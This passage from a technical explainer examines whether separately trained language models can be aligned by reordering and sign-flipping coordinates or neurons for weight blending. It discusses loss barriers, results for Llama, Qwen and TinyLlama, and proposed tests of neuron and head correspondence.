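The layer cannot store the entries of 0.5, which mix the two coordinates. The rotation would be exact if the two coordinates had equal gains in every normalisation layer, but Sweeney found no such pair in five public models. Absorbing the gains into the next matrices removes this restriction.

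Sweeney tested how much the signs matter for blending:

| Models | No alignment | Reordering only | Reordering and signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and a scrambled, fine-tuned copy | 6.14 | 7.69 | 0.00 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B and a scrambled copy | 6.36 | 6.47 | 0.00 |
| Two 10M-parameter models from separate seeds | 1.68 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

In the first two rows, Sweeney scrambled the coordinates and then undid the known change. These tests confirm the algebra but don't cover independently trained models. The last row compares two models trained on the same data from different seeds. Sweeney estimated their alignment by pairing coordinates whose activations had a strong positive or negative correlation. Including the signs lowered the barrier by about a third, but the models are tiny and were trained for only 1,000 steps.

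Individual coordinates mostly don't correspond between separately trained public models. Sweeney compared Qwen2-0.5B with Qwen2.5-0.5B and found that only 28 of 896 coordinates had the same partner and sign on encyclopedia text, mathematics problems and code. For two separately trained versions of TinyLlama, only 10 of 2,048 did. By contrast, 96.2% of coordinates kept their position between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version, which share an ancestor.

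Some of the 28 matches are probably real. Ten had opposite signs in the two models, and Sweeney pushed each of these coordinates in one model and its partner in the other. For large pushes, the changes in the two models' outputs had an average correlation of 0.185 when the sign was reversed as predicted, and −0.010 when it was unchanged. The correlation of 0.185 is still weak, so even the matched coordinates have largely different effects.

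For the larger Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a complete signed reordering of the coordinates predicted new activations worse than the average did. A general rotation did slightly better than the average, and an unrestricted linear map did much better. The models' residual streams therefore contain related information but divide it among the coordinates differently.

### Does a low barrier mean that the parts match?

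A low barrier shows that some equivalent version of model B is compatible with model A. The test measures only the loss of the whole blended model, so it cannot establish that each neuron or head in A has a counterpart in B.

A zero barrier with simple weight matching would be good evidence that many neurons correspond, because averaging mismatched neurons distorts their outputs. Suppose two paired ReLU neurons from models A and B have orthogonal input vectors and orthogonal output vectors. On an input that only A's neuron responds to, the averaged neuron has half the activation, and its output vector is half of A's plus half of B's. A's contribution therefore falls to a quarter of its original size, and the neuron adds an equally strong unwanted signal in the direction of B's output vector. If this happened throughout a model that depends on its feed-forward layers, we would expect the loss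 to rise sharply.

The evidence for language models is weaker because the low barriers only appear after training on the loss. In Li and Shen's experiments, weight matching paired the neurons but left the Pythia-160M barrier at 6.04. Training then lowered it to 0.18 without changing the pairs. The pairs may have been right and only the rotation wrong, or training may have found a rotation, and maps inside the heads, that make the blend work even though many pairs are poor. Repeating the training with randomly paired neurons could distinguish these explanations. If that also gave a low barrier, the 0.18 would be little evidence that the paired neurons correspond.

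In a related test on image models, Theus and colleagues found that the barrier reached zero within one or two passes through the data when they started from weight matching, but was still above zero after 15 passes when they didn't. A good start therefore helps, but weight matching supplies both the pairs and the first rotation, so it's unclear from this result which of them matters.

Even weight matching may succeed without matching individual neurons well. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) cites an analysis in which weight matching lowers barriers by aligning the strongest singular vectors of the weight matrices. A singular vector combines many neurons, so the strongest ones could be aligned even if most neurons are not.

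A high barrier is also inconclusive. Both methods pair neurons and heads one to one within the same layer, so they would miss a neuron that appears one layer later in the other model, or one whose function is split among three neurons there. The search may also fail to find a good alignment even when one exists.

### Measuring similarity after alignment

The most direct test would be to align two models that differ only in their seed, then compute the cosines between the input vectors and between the output vectors of each pair of neurons, and between the QK products and between the OV products of each pair of heads. If the models use rotary encoding, the test would include the QK products at several distances. The five GPT-2 models in which Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons would be suitable.

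Alignment makes weights more similar even when the parts are unrelated, because it searches through many rotations and pairings for the best fit. The cosines therefore need a baseline. One could fit the rotation to the token embeddings alone, so that it does not depend on the neurons or heads, and then pair a layer of A with both the corresponding layer of B and a distant one. If the parts recur, the cosines should be much higher for the corresponding layer.

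Low cosines between the weights of paired neurons would not prove that the neurons behave differently. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues explain in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) that the inputs to a layer often occupy only a few of the available directions, so neurons with different weights can behave almost identically. One should therefore also compare the paired neurons' activations on the same text, or compute the cosines only over directions in which the residual stream varies.

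A stricter test would replace one head or neuron in A with its aligned partner from B and measure the loss, then repeat this with a randomly chosen one from the same layer of B. A much lower loss with the partner would show that the two have similar functions, which interpolating all the weights at once cannot show.

Neither Theus and colleagues nor Li and Shen report how similar individual neurons or heads are after alignment. Sweeney's count of matching coordinates comes closest, but it counts coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons or heads.
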